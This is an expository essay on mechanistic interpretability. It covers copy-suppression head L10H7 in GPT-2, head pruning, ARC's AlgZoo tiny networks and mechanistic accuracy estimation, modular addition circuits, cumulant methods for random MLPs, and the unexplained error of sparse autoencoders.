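The last two rows test whether McDougall and colleagues understand why the head attends where it does. In the 76.9% version, the head still uses its real attention pattern for the remaining words. In the stricter version, they recalculated the attention using only the information that should matter, which is how strongly the model already predicts each word. Nanda, who supervised the work, said in the dialogue that a more specific explanation of this kind brought the figure down to 30–40%. The paper reports 25% for the simplest attempt, and 61% after the researchers included closely related words, such as plurals and capitalised forms, and fitted a correction for each token in the vocabulary.

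They then looked at 57 cases, out of 6,000, in which even the improved version was badly wrong. In 39 of them, the real head was attending most to a capitalised word. They suspected that the head was still suppressing repeated words there, and that their version did not fully capture when it does so. If so, the unexplained behaviour comes from an incomplete account of when the head acts, rather than from a second function. But they also concluded from the 61% that the head has other important functions, so the question remains open.

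McDougall and colleagues also ran the test on other heads in the last three layers. L10H7 scored highest, as it should if the explanation is specific to it. However, the simplifications also preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads, which don't mainly suppress repeated words, so part of the 76.9% must come from features that late attention heads share. Such a percentage is hard to interpret without knowing what a wrong explanation would have scored. The same problem arises with neurons, where a rule that ignored the explanation outscored GPT-4.

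A head with several unrelated jobs would get a low score for a different reason. If a head copied names, closed brackets and tracked quotation marks, and each job accounted for a third of its effect, a perfect explanation of the first job would score about 33%. That is well below L10H7, even though nothing about the head is hard to understand. Perfect explanations of all three jobs would together score 100%. So a low score can mean that researchers have fully explained one of several jobs or partly explained the only one.

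It can also be hard to tell how many jobs a head does. Before the study of L10H7, researchers had found this type of head in two settings. They called it a negative name mover in the name task, where it lowered the score of the right name, and an anti-induction head on repeated sequences, where it lowered the score of the repeated word. From those results alone, someone could have concluded that it was polysemantic. But in both settings the head lowers the score of a word that has already appeared and that the model is about to predict again, so one description covers both. Some other heads that seem to do many things may also turn out to be simpler, but L10H7 can't show how many.

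### Are the interpretable heads the important ones?

If the unexplained heads contribute little, a researcher who has explained the others has explained most of what attention does. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews the work on this. In 2019, Michel and colleagues removed each of BERT's 144 heads in turn and found that most made little difference. In the same year, Voita and colleagues trained models with a switch on each head and a penalty for using more heads. They concluded that specialized heads contribute the most and the rest can be pruned.

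These experiments test different things. Michel and colleagues removed a head from a finished network, so the other heads kept their weights. Voita and colleagues switched heads off during training, so the remaining heads could learn to take over their work. A head that seems dispensable at the end of that training may have been doing something important at the start. Their result shows that a model can manage without most of its heads, but not that those heads were idle in the original network.

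Even without further training, other heads can compensate for a removed head within a single run. Kadem and Zheng describe two heads that do the same job. Removing either one has a small effect, so both look unimportant, but removing both has a large effect. L10H7 has a partner of this kind in the next layer. Once L10H7 has lowered a word's score, the partner has less to suppress. If researchers remove L10H7, the word keeps its high score and the partner suppresses it instead.

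When McDougall and colleagues removed all three name movers, L10H7 and its partner accounted for 39% of the compensation by later heads. These two heads normally push against the right name because the name movers promote it, so they stop when the name movers are removed. Backup heads accounted for much of the rest. They normally attend little to a name that the name movers have already copied, but they start copying it when the name movers are gone. The researchers could not fully explain what triggers this change.

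Researchers can measure how much a head contributes in the unaltered network by holding the later components fixed and changing only what the head sends directly to the output. By this measure, the name mover heads are clearly important. They look less important if later heads can respond to the change, and they might look unnecessary if the whole model could retrain. Researchers who report a link between interpretability and importance therefore need to say which measure they used.

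The choice of heads for study also creates a link between interpretability and importance. Researchers found the name movers by looking for the heads with the largest effect on a task, so these well-explained heads would be expected to matter. L10H7 mostly affects the output directly, so researchers could test an explanation of it without tracing its influence through other components. Almost all heads in the first nine layers of GPT-2 Small have small direct effects, so whatever they contribute has to pass through later parts of the network. They may be very important, but the direct-effect test can't measure that indirect influence. A fair comparison would score every head, including the early ones, for both interpretability and importance, which would require more than the direct-effect test.

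### A slope, two groups or a long tail

The evidence is against a fixed division of neurons into a small interpretable minority and everything else. GPT-2 XL seemed to have one, with less than 1% of neurons scoring above 0.8 and most of the others near zero. In Llama, with more attempts per neuron and a better scorer, typical scores were in the middle of the range. Some of that difference may come from the models rather than the tools, but a low score from one explainer in 2023 is poor evidence that a neuron can't be explained.

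In layers 14 to 18 and layers 30 and 31 of Llama, Choi and colleagues found score distributions with two peaks, where many neurons scored well, many scored badly, and fewer fell in between. Those layers may contain two kinds of neuron. Two peaks could also appear if all the neurons were alike but the explainer either noticed a neuron's pattern or missed it, as with the "ab" neuron, whose candidate descriptions scored either 0.86 or no more than 0.28.

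Generating more descriptions for the neurons in the lower peak would help to separate these possibilities. If the explainer missed good descriptions by chance, some neurons should move to the upper peak, but most should stay where they are if they are polysemantic or have no short description. In a large sample of neurons, the average rose quickly over the first few attempts and then flattened towards a limit, which was higher for better explainers. But an average can't show whether every neuron gains a little or a few gain a lot, so it doesn't explain the two peaks.

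In the remaining layers, difficulty is better described as rising gradually. People or models can partly describe many of the neurons, and there is no obvious point at which description stops working. This is mildly encouraging for the easiest-first programme, since it suggests that the next neuron is usually only a little harder than the last. It is less helpful for understanding rare behaviour, because all these surveys rely mainly on the texts that activate a neuron most. A neuron with a high score may do something quite different when it is weakly active, as Elhage and colleagues found in the models they had designed to be easier to interpret.

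## What complete analyses of very small networks show

Surveys score components one at a time, so even high scores for every component wouldn't show that the explanations together explain the whole network. In a very small network, researchers can try to explain everything, which avoids selecting only the easy parts. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research organisation, published *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks for this purpose. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, or weights, and each does a simple task, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. GPT-2 Small, by comparison, has about 124 million parameters.

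The largest of these networks that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC has also put substantial effort into one with 432 parameters but has not fully understood it.

### Predicting accuracy from the weights

ARC has an unusually demanding standard for explanations. It wants a mechanistic estimate, which is an estimate of the network's accuracy deduced from its weights. Researchers usually measure accuracy by sampling, which means running the network on many random inputs and counting the right answers. Sampling estimates accuracy well but doesn't explain why the network is that accurate.

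ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the difference. Suppose a simple argument from the weights suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 tested inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimate can take into account only those 100 inputs, which could be a tiny fraction of all possible ones, because nothing in the argument implies that the rest are similar. A mechanistic estimate of 1 would require an explanation of why the network always outputs 1.

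Such an explanation would be most useful for rare failures. If a failure requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is one in $10^{18}$, and nobody could run the network often enough to observe it. But someone who knew from the weights that the conditions were independent could estimate the probability of each one separately, with about three million runs in total.

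ARC judges a mechanistic estimate in two ways. One is to compare its error with that of sampling, given the same amount of computing. Sampling is hard to beat on a small network. One run of the 432-parameter network takes about 2,900 multiplications, so a laptop can do 10,000 runs in a fraction of a second, which would usually give the network's accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC conjectures that a mechanistic estimate can always do at least as well as sampling if it is given suitable advice about the network's structure, and calls this the matching sampling principle.

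The other way is surprise accounting, which measures how much luck an explanation leaves unaccounted for. The unit is the bit, which is the surprise of guessing one coin toss correctly. If a researcher checks a property of the weights that would hold by chance one time in eight, this adds three bits to the total. The total also includes any surprise about the network's accuracy that remains once the explanation is known. Training selects the weights, and this selection can also be measured in bits. ARC considers a network fully understood if the total surprise is no larger than the number of bits of selection that produced it.

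Under this scheme, a long list of test results is a very bad explanation. Each right answer to a two-option question takes up to one bit to record, so 10,000 of them could take nearly 10,000 bits, far more than the weights of a tiny network could hold.

Neither standard requires that a person can follow the explanation. ARC expects that explanations of large networks will be written in a formal language and may be as long, and as incomprehensible to people, as the networks themselves. It aims to develop an algorithm that can use them. An explanation that passes ARC's test might therefore not help anyone understand how the network works, and one that satisfies a human reader can still fail.

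### Ten parameters

ARC has spent by far the most time on the networks that find the second-largest number. They are recurrent, which means that they read a list one number at a time and apply the same weights at every step. A network with $d$ neurons that reads $n$ numbers works like this:

$$h_0 = 0, \qquad h_{t+1} = \text{ReLU}(W^{hh}h_t + W^{hi}x_t), \qquad \text{scores} = W^{oh}h_n$$

Here $h_t$ is the list of neuron activations after $t$ numbers, and $x_t$ is the next number. $W^{hh}$ holds the weights between neurons, $W^{hi}$ the weights from the input, and $W^{oh}$ the weights to the output. After the last number, the network scores each position in the input list, and its answer is the position with the highest score.

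| Parameters | Neurons | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Accuracy of ARC's hand-built version | ARC's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | about 99.99% | 100% | Fully understood |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% | More or less understood |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | 99%, with 22 neurons | Not fully understood |

The second-largest of two numbers is the smaller one. The smallest network gets this wrong about once in 13,000 tries, and ARC can derive that error rate from the network's weights.

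As long as the same ReLU neurons stay on, meaning above zero, the whole network is linear. If one draws every possible pair $(x_0, x_1)$ as a point on a plane, the plane divides into six wedges that meet at the origin. Within each wedge, the score for the second position minus the score for the first is

$$a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$$

where $a_0$ and $a_1$ are positive numbers that differ from wedge to wedge. The network should prefer the second position exactly when $x_0$ is larger than $x_1$. In four of the wedges, it is enough to check which of $a_0$ and $a_1$ is larger to prove that the network is always right there. The other two wedges straddle the line $x_0 = x_1$, where the right answer changes, so the network is perfect there only if $a_0$ and $a_1$ are equal. They match to about one part in 2,048. The network therefore switches its answer slightly off the line, and the slivers in between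 make up about one part in $2\pi \times 2{,}048$ of the plane, or 1 in 13,000.

ARC got this result from a few operations, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs. The analysis also led to a hand-built version that is never wrong and whose weights are all 1 or −1. After this network reads both numbers, one neuron holds $x_1 - x_0$ if that is positive, and the other holds $x_0 - x_1$ if that is positive.

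The surprise in the explanation comes from the checks:

| What ARC checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the four weights between neurons is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which of $a_0$ and $a_1$ is larger in each of four wedges | 4 |
| That $a_0$ and $a_1$ match to one part in $2^{11}$ in each of the other two | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

Steps that work for any weights, such as the algebra that produces the formula, add no surprise. Almost no surprise remains, because the calculation is essentially exact.

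Random weights would pass all these checks about once in a trillion tries, which is equivalent to about 40 bits of selection. ARC says this plausibly matches the amount of selection that training did, since training probably had to push $a_0$ and $a_1$ close together to get such a low error rate. But ARC did not measure that amount. It can't exceed the storage that the weights take up, which would be 320 bits at 32 bits per weight, but this upper bound doesn't settle whether 40 is low enough. The verdict of "fully understood" therefore rests partly on judgement, although it's hard to think of anything about this network that the analysis leaves out.

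### Thirty-two parameters

ARC calls its analysis of the smallest network "pretty 'brute force'" because it checked the wedges more or less one by one. It no longer considered that good enough for the network with four neurons and three numbers, so it looked for approximate symmetries in the weights. If one part of the network is nearly a mirror image of another, researchers can analyse one and reuse the result for the other, which saves both computing and bits. This introduces some error because the parts don't match exactly.

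ARC produced two estimates for this network, which exploit different symmetries and so need different amounts of computing. An estimate for one network could be accurate by luck, so the researchers added noise to the weights many times and measured the average error over the altered copies. The method roughly matched sampling. ARC is less sure that this amounts to full understanding than it was for the smallest network.

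With ten parameters, a mechanistic estimate was far more efficient than sampling, but with 32 it was only about as efficient and took much more work.

### Five neurons out of sixteen

The network with 432 parameters finds the second-largest of ten numbers. ARC looked for features in it, much as researchers do in larger models, and found them in the neurons that it numbers 2 and 4. These two receive almost nothing from the other fourteen. After rescaling, their weights are approximately

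$$\text{neuron 2} = \text{ReLU}(n_2 + n_4), \qquad \text{neuron 4} = \text{ReLU}(x - n_2 - n_4)$$

where $n_2$ and $n_4$ are the activations from the previous step and $x$ is the new number. Given the list 1, 3, 2, they behave as follows:

| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum | Largest so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

After the network reads the 3, neuron 2 holds the old total, 1, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which 3 exceeds it, 2. After it reads the 2, which does not exceed the total of 3, neuron 4 is zero and neuron 2 holds the whole total. The two neurons always sum to the largest number so far, or to zero if every number has been negative.

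Neuron 7 subtracts the newest number from this sum. In the example, its values would be 0, 0 and then 1, because the last number, 2, is one less than the maximum. Neuron 6 does something similar with a maximum that leaves out the second-newest number, and neuron 1 with one that leaves out the third-newest. These leave-one-out maxima are useful because removing a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. Leaving the 3 out of 1, 3, 2 gives a maximum of 2, while leaving out either of the other numbers still gives 3.

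A person can follow all of this. It is a small example of interpreting the easiest parts first, and it stopped after five neurons. Most of the other eleven are connected to many neurons at once, so ARC couldn't isolate them in the same way.

ARC built a network by hand that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and is right 99% of the time. But it needs 22 neurons and the trained network has only 16, so the trained network can't work in exactly the same way. ARC has not matched most of the trained network's neurons to hand-built ones. Training may have fit a similar method into fewer neurons, which would resemble superposition, or the unmatched neurons may use a different method.

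ARC argues that people who hope to understand language models completely should first be able to fully understand networks like this one, because language models can easily do the same tasks. ARC seems right about the general level of skill required, but a language model's own method for finding the second-largest number may be less tangled than this network's, since a large model has far more capacity for an orderly one.

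### Why the method for the small networks fails

Checking every wedge quickly becomes infeasible as the network and the list grow. A recurrent network takes one step for each number in the list, and each neuron can be on or off at each step. Two neurons over two steps allow at most 16 on-off patterns, four neurons over three steps allow 4,096, and sixteen neurons over ten steps allow about $10^{48}$. Many of these patterns never occur, but ARC still expects the number of wedges, or linear regions, to grow exponentially with depth. Checking each one would take longer than sampling. The resulting explanation would also take far more bits than the weights contain, so it wouldn't count as understanding even with enough computing power.

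Explaining the network with features avoids the long list of regions but introduces approximations. The weights of neurons 2 and 4 are only close to 1 and −1, and the network feeds its own activations back in at every step. If a researcher treated a hypothetical weight of 0.98 as 1, a signal that passed through it nine times would shrink by 17%, but the explanation would predict no change. Errors in the explanation of one neuron also carry over to the neurons that depend on it, and ARC reports that the errors become more significant as the neurons get more complex.

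These errors matter because the network's accuracy depends on how it chooses between similar numbers, and an explanation that is nearly right about every neuron may be badly wrong about those choices. ARC did not derive an adequate estimate of the 95.3% accuracy from its explanation of the five neurons, so it calls the explanation incomplete. It expects that doing so would require combining features with the symmetry-based method and having an algorithm do most of the analysis.

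### What readers found in the other neurons

ARC invited others to try, and at least two readers did. One, commenting on ARC's post, modelled neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 using only three quantities: the largest number so far, the second-largest so far, and the time since the largest appeared. This model accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the neurons' activity, though closer to 95% in some subsets of cases. The reader had only a partial idea of how the weights produced this pattern, and the analysis did not cover the other ten neurons.

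Martin Keane tried to explain the whole network. He found that removing almost any neuron badly hurt its accuracy, so the unexplained neurons also contribute. He sorted most of the neurons into groups he called comparators, wave neurons and bridge neurons. In his account, the activations follow a spiral as the network processes the list, and the output weights convert the angle on this spiral into a position. A smaller adjustment, about a quarter of the size, distinguishes whether the largest or the second-largest number came first.

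Keane also found that the network is right 100% of the time if every number except the two largest is set to zero, which made its workings much easier to see. The network gets nearly one in twenty ordinary lists wrong, so those mistakes must depend on the eight smaller numbers he had removed. An explanation of the simplified case could be correct and still wrongly predict 100% accuracy on ordinary lists. This illustrates the critics' worry about edge cases, because simplifying the inputs to reveal a mechanism can also hide its failures.

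An ARC researcher asked Keane whether he could turn his argument into an estimate of accuracy by deducing the patterns from the weights instead of observing them in runs. Keane replied that he was getting close. He had noticed that after a large number arrives, the set of active neurons follows a fairly stable sequence. Fixing that sequence let him multiply the steps into a single linear operation and study it with ordinary methods. The operation behaves quite differently depending on which of the two largest numbers comes first, and it differs for every pair of positions. This is progress on neurons that ARC had left unexplained, but it relies on knowing which neurons will be active, and it didn't produce the estimate.

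ARC's formal challenge is to estimate this network's accuracy as well as sampling does with the same amount of computing, averaged over noisy copies of its weights. Nobody appears to have met it. In late May 2026, ARC still described such methods for trained networks as challenging "even for tiny models". A researcher who works with ARC and posts as Mikewins is more optimistic about individual networks. He guesses that estimates for many simple networks like those in AlgZoo may be not much harder than for random networks, and possibly easier, while finding an algorithm that works on any trained network has to be harder. If he is right, somebody with enough ingenuity could solve the 432-parameter network without finding a method that works on others.

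### Modular addition

The small transformer that learned to do modular addition with waves shows what such ingenuity can look like. Nanda, Chan and colleagues reverse-engineered it in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). It has one layer, and it adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by 113. Its waves for each number $a$ are $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, at a handful of frequencies. For each frequency $w$ is a multiple of $2\pi/113$, so the waves wrap round at 113 just as the sums do. The network then combines the waves for $a$ and $b$ to get $\cos(w(a+b))$ and $\sin(w(a+b))$, and scores each possible answer $c$ by

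$$\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

which is largest when $c$ is the right answer.

A single low-frequency wave would separate neighbouring answers poorly. At the lowest frequency, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by one scores 0.998. At 50 times that frequency, the same wrong answer scores −0.94. Different wrong answers score close to 1 at each frequency, so when the network adds several frequencies together, the right answer has the highest total.

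This account described the MLP layer's inputs and outputs but left largely unexplained how the layer turns one into the other. Combining the waves requires multiplication, which a ReLU neuron can't do. Researchers could confirm that the layer worked by testing all 12,769 pairs of numbers, but ARC doesn't accept that kind of brute force for larger networks.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, opened up the layer in networks of a closely related type, where attention does little more than add the two numbers' waves. By a school identity,

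$$\cos(wa) + \cos(wb) = 2\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

so the layer already receives a wave that depends on the sum, but at half the required angle. Each neuron gets this wave with a different shift, $\varphi$, and cuts off the negative part. Its output weight is proportional to $\cos(2\varphi)$. Writing $\theta$ for $w(a+b)$, and leaving aside the factor that depends on $a-b$, the sum over many neurons approximates an integral:

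$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\left[\cos\left(\tfrac{\theta}{2}+\varphi\right)\right]\cos(2\varphi)\,d\varphi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\theta$$

This is the wave the network needs, at the full angle. Each neuron supplies the area of one narrow rectangle under the curve, as in the textbook method of numerical integration, so more neurons give a better approximation. When $\theta$ is zero, the result is 18% too large with eight evenly spaced neurons, 4% too large with sixteen, and off by about 1% with 32. The factor left aside changes the strength of the signal. It can be close to zero for some pairs of numbers, but those pairs differ from one frequency to another.

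The layer that had looked like the hard part turned out to have a short, exact description. Studying more neurons one at a time might not have revealed it, because each neuron alone is just a shifted wave with its lower half missing, and a longer list of them wouldn't have suggested an integral. The idea came from treating the layer as a whole and asking what it would compute with infinitely many neurons. This supports the view that difficulty depends on the unit of analysis, and it is evidence against assuming that whatever resists current methods must lack a simple structure.

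Modular addition is only one case, though, and a favourable one because it has a perfect symmetry. Shifting every number round the circle leaves the problem essentially unchanged, and waves are the natural way to describe such a symmetry. A list of ten numbers lacks this symmetry because it has a beginning and an end. Keane's spiral suggests that a rotating signal may be part of the answer in the 432-parameter network too, but an identity as neat as the one above may not explain it. ARC cites the work on modular addition as an earlier attempt at full understanding, but it doesn't think the field is close to fully understanding ARC's own networks.

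### Networks with random weights

ARC regards the analysis of AlgZoo as a warm-up. It works mainly on algorithms that produce estimates without a person having to find the features, and it began with untrained networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares this starting point to the base case in a proof by induction. Every network starts with random weights, so if researchers can produce an estimate for a random network, they can try to update it after each step of training.

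If a single neuron's input is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, its average output after the ReLU is exactly $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.399. This formula gives the average without running the neuron on any inputs. An estimate from 100 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.06.

In a deep network, the inputs to later layers are no longer exactly normal, and the neurons vary together in complicated ways. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) tracks this with cumulants, which are summary statistics of a distribution. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are all zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far the activations depart from one. Without running the network on any input, the algorithm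 starts with the known cumulants of the input distribution and calculates each layer's cumulants, up to a maximum order $K$, from those of the layer before.

Wide layers help because each neuron adds up many small random contributions, which makes its input close to normal. For a fixed number of layers, the squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/n^K$, where $n$ is the number of neurons per layer. A simpler version of the algorithm dropped terms that are tiny for two different neurons but not for a neuron paired with itself, and its error stopped shrinking as networks got wider. A layer of 256 neurons has about 17 million third-order cumulants and over four billion fourth-order ones, so Wu and colleagues store them in compressed form.

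On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions of the algorithm beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. They do even better on rare events. In one test, the algorithm used about as much computing as 5,695 runs of the network. An event with a probability of one in 570,000 will usually not occur in that many runs, so sampling gives almost no information about how likely it is. The algorithm estimated such probabilities with a relative error below 30%.

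An algorithm can predict a random network's average behaviour very well from its weights, even though the network has no curve detectors or name movers and a researcher surveying its neurons would probably rate them all as uninterpretable. A component that no one can describe may therefore not make an estimate less accurate, provided that it behaves like noise. Wu and colleagues suggest dividing a trained network's weights into a structured part that training selected and a random part that can be treated statistically.

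Nobody has yet shown that this works. In a trained network, particular higher-order cumulants can become important, and an algorithm that stops at a fixed order would miss them. ARC suspects that the algorithm will need information, updated throughout training, about which cumulants to track. Wu and colleagues successfully used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, but this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, possibly because the network stopped being random as it learned. The results also cover only MLPs. ARC expects random recurrent networks, the type used in the AlgZoo case study, to be much more difficult because they use the same weights at every step, which can produce interesting structure by chance.

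Even for random MLPs, the advantage disappears as the network gets deeper:

| Hidden layers, each with 256 neurons | Best versions compared with sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | Better by a factor of about 1,000 |
| 4 | Better by a factor of about 10 to 100 |
| 8 | Worse once the algorithm tracks fourth-order cumulants |

Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most a constant times $(L/n)^K$, where $L$ is the number of hidden layers. If so, going from 4 layers to 32 at the same width would raise this limit 64-fold for $K=2$ and 512-fold for $K=3$. The relative error of sampling depends only on the number of runs, so it doesn't grow with depth. A wider network would restore the mechanistic method's advantage at any given depth, but whether any mechanistic method can match sampling as depth grows without limit is an open question.

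ARC has set up a competition on the problem, with a prize pool of $100,000. According to AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, contestants receive the weights of random networks and must estimate the average activations within a fixed computing budget, by any method they like. ARC strongly expects the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling altogether, but the best methods in the first phase, which used 32-layer networks, still relied on it. One contestant, jamesrahenry, described careful sampling as "the actual frontier". Another, skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, ran each network on a fixed set of well-spread inputs, chosen without looking at the weights, and reported an error 2.7 times lower than that of ordinary random sampling. These are contestants' own accounts of a six-week public test, so they are weak evidence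 about what is ultimately possible. For now, running a deep, untrained network still seems to predict its behaviour better than reasoning from its weights.

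## What sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs leave unexplained

A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error measures part of what researchers can't yet explain in a language model. The error may come partly from ordinary features that the autoencoder hasn't learned yet, which a larger autoencoder should find. It may also contain something that no sum of a few features can express, and adding more latents won't remove that.

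### Why a small error can be expensive

Researchers usually report the error as the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\text{average of } \|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\text{average of } \|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

Here $x$ is the original activation vector, $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction and $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. An autoencoder that reconstructs every activation perfectly scores 0, and one that always outputs the average scores 1. The autoencoders that Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 left at most 35% unexplained, according to figures that Shi and colleagues collected.

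A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction can score well and still make the model perform much worse. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* substituted an autoencoder's output at only one layer of GPT-4, five-sixths of the way through the network, and performance fell to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

The autoencoder's loss recovered was still 98.2%, because the score compares it with setting the layer's activations to zero, which ruins the model's predictions. Even 1.8% of that damage is a lot. If zeroing raised the loss from 2 to 12 (invented figures), the autoencoder would add 0.18. Loss falls slowly as training compute increases, so lowering it by 0.18 could easily take ten times as much compute. Shlegeris and Greenblatt raised this problem about high scores in general.

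A small error can also matter a lot, because autoencoders learn to reproduce the directions in which activations vary most, while the model may rely more on other directions. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, who split concept vectors into two components. The component aligned with directions that make the model more likely to produce particular words typically held only 6–7% of the variance. When the researchers swapped it for the same component of another concept, that concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the much larger remainder had this effect in only 5%. The experiment used proprietary models, and Shi and colleagues found no replication. They also cite an opposite case, in which an autoencoder used 593 latents for a direction that varied a great deal but had no effect on behaviour after the first position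 in the text.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show how badly a single direction can distort the measure. Many language models have a few extremely large activations, which can put up to 99.9% of the variance along one direction. If that direction has a share $w$ of the variance, and the autoencoder reproduces it almost perfectly, then

$$\text{FVU outside that direction} \approx \frac{\text{reported FVU}}{1 - w}$$

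In Qwen-2.5-7B, an open language model, Delisle and Tan's sparse autoencoders left only 0.04% of the total variance unexplained. But a single dominant direction accounts for nearly all of the total, and the autoencoders left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. Delisle and Tan then removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards. This cut the remaining error by a third in Qwen but by less than 5% in the other models they tested, so most of the error has some other cause.

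### What the error consists of

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error itself. They used public autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B and for two sizes of Gemma 2, Google's family of open models. For each autoencoder, they looked for the matrix $B$ that best predicts the error from the original activations:

$$x - \hat{x} = Bx + r$$

They call $Bx$ the linear error and the part the matrix can't predict, $r$, the nonlinear error. They fitted $B$ on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000.

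Separating linear from nonlinear error is informative because missing features should mostly produce linear error. If an autoencoder has no latent for "mentions a river", its reconstructions of activations on texts about rivers will lack that feature's direction. A weighted sum of the original activations can still measure how strongly the river feature is present, and so can predict this part of the error. Nonlinear error is harder to attribute to missing features. It could come from structure in the model that isn't a sum of directions, or from the autoencoder activating the wrong latents.

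The matrix predicted roughly half of the error, ranging from 15% to 72% depending on the autoencoder. The size of the error was even more predictable. Larger autoencoders mostly did poorly on the same tokens as smaller ones.

In the middle layers of Gemma 2, larger dictionaries (sets of learned features, or latents) reduced only the linear part of the error. The nonlinear part stayed roughly constant as long as the number of latents active on each token was fixed. Both parts would have to shrink towards zero for larger dictionaries to eventually eliminate the error. In some other layers, the nonlinear error fell somewhat as dictionaries grew, although there were fewer autoencoders to compare. Allowing more latents to be active on each token also reduced it, but this makes the description of each token longer.

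Shi and colleagues quote a formula that Engels and colleagues fitted to the total error in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, where $n$ is the number of latents:

$$\text{FVU} = 0.186 + 2.708\, n^{-0.317}$$

| Latents | Variance unexplained, from the formula |
|---|---|
| 16,000 | 31% |
| 131,000 | 25% |
| 1 million | 22% |
| 16 million | 20% |
| 1 billion | 19% |

The figures at the bottom of the table are extrapolations. At 16,000 latents, the linear and nonlinear errors each accounted for about 15% of the variance. If the nonlinear error stays at 15% while the total error falls to 19%, it would make up about four-fifths of the remaining error. The rest would be linear error that also persists.

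OpenAI had found a similar floor for GPT-4. With 64 latents active per token, its fitted formula implies that about 19% of the variance would remain unexplained however large the autoencoder became. The close match may be a coincidence, because the two studies used different models and prepared the activations differently. OpenAI's researchers hadn't expected a floor, and suggested that part of the activations might be unstructured noise. They tested autoencoders on pure random noise, and estimated that a dictionary 100 times larger would reduce the error by about 17%, compared with 70% on GPT-2 Small. Larger language models also needed more latents to reach the same error.

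These results are evidence against the claim that scaling up sparse autoencoders will be enough. But the error that remains could come from the autoencoders themselves, so it doesn't show that the model is doing a strange kind of computation. To investigate, Engels and colleagues trained new autoencoders on each part of the error. The one trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of it unexplained, against 54% for the linear error, and its latents were slightly less interpretable. The difference is real but not large. A better method of choosing which latents to activate reduced the total error by 3–5% but barely changed the nonlinear part, so poor choices among the existing latents are probably not its main cause. Both parts harmed the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so the nonlinear error can't be noise that the model ignores.

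Later work supports the idea that much of the linear error consists of missing features. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) repeats the analysis with autoencoders trained only on clinical text, which had less to learn than general-purpose ones. They left a smaller error, and a smaller share of it was linear. This is what one would expect if a narrower subject leaves fewer features to miss but doesn't remove the source of the nonlinear error.

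Shi and colleagues list several possible sources for that other problem. A model may use dense structure, in which many directions are active at once, and an autoencoder that can use only a few latents will lose some of it. A feature may also follow a curve instead of a straight direction. For example, one model's count of the characters in a line of text traces a curve, which an autoencoder has to approximate with many short pieces. Some autoencoders also systematically underestimate how strongly a feature is present. If the cause is density or curvature, the missing structure might still be understandable with a different tool, which would favour the view that difficulty depends on the unit of analysis.

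Parameter decomposition, which divides up a network's weights instead of its activations, is one such tool. Shi and colleagues report a 2026 test on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The number of pieces in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000, even when the method was allowed eight times as many pieces as in its smallest run. Transcoders, by contrast, used more latents as their dictionaries grew. The stable count suggests that parameter decomposition may be finding units that really exist in the network. But it also leaves something unexplained, because an adversary could still find combinations of supposedly irrelevant pieces whose removal drastically changed the output.

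### Why dictionaries find common concepts first

Many of the missing features are probably rare. Training uses an autoencoder's limited number of latents where they most reduce the average error. The reduction from each latent is roughly the frequency of its feature multiplied by the error it removes each time. If two features are equally strong, a latent for one that occurs once every thousand tokens therefore reduces the average error 1,000 times as much as a latent for one that occurs once every million.

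In 2024, Anthropic looked for features representing particular chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. According to Engels and colleagues, how often a concept occurred predicted whether an autoencoder had learned a feature for it.

Sparse autoencoders need many more latents to capture rare concepts. In ordinary text, the thousandth most common word occurs very roughly one-thousandth as often as the most common one. If concepts follow the same pattern, a dictionary needs about 1,000 times as many latents to include concepts that are 1,000 times rarer. The actual number is likely to be higher, because larger dictionaries also use some of their extra latents for finer versions of features that smaller dictionaries already have.

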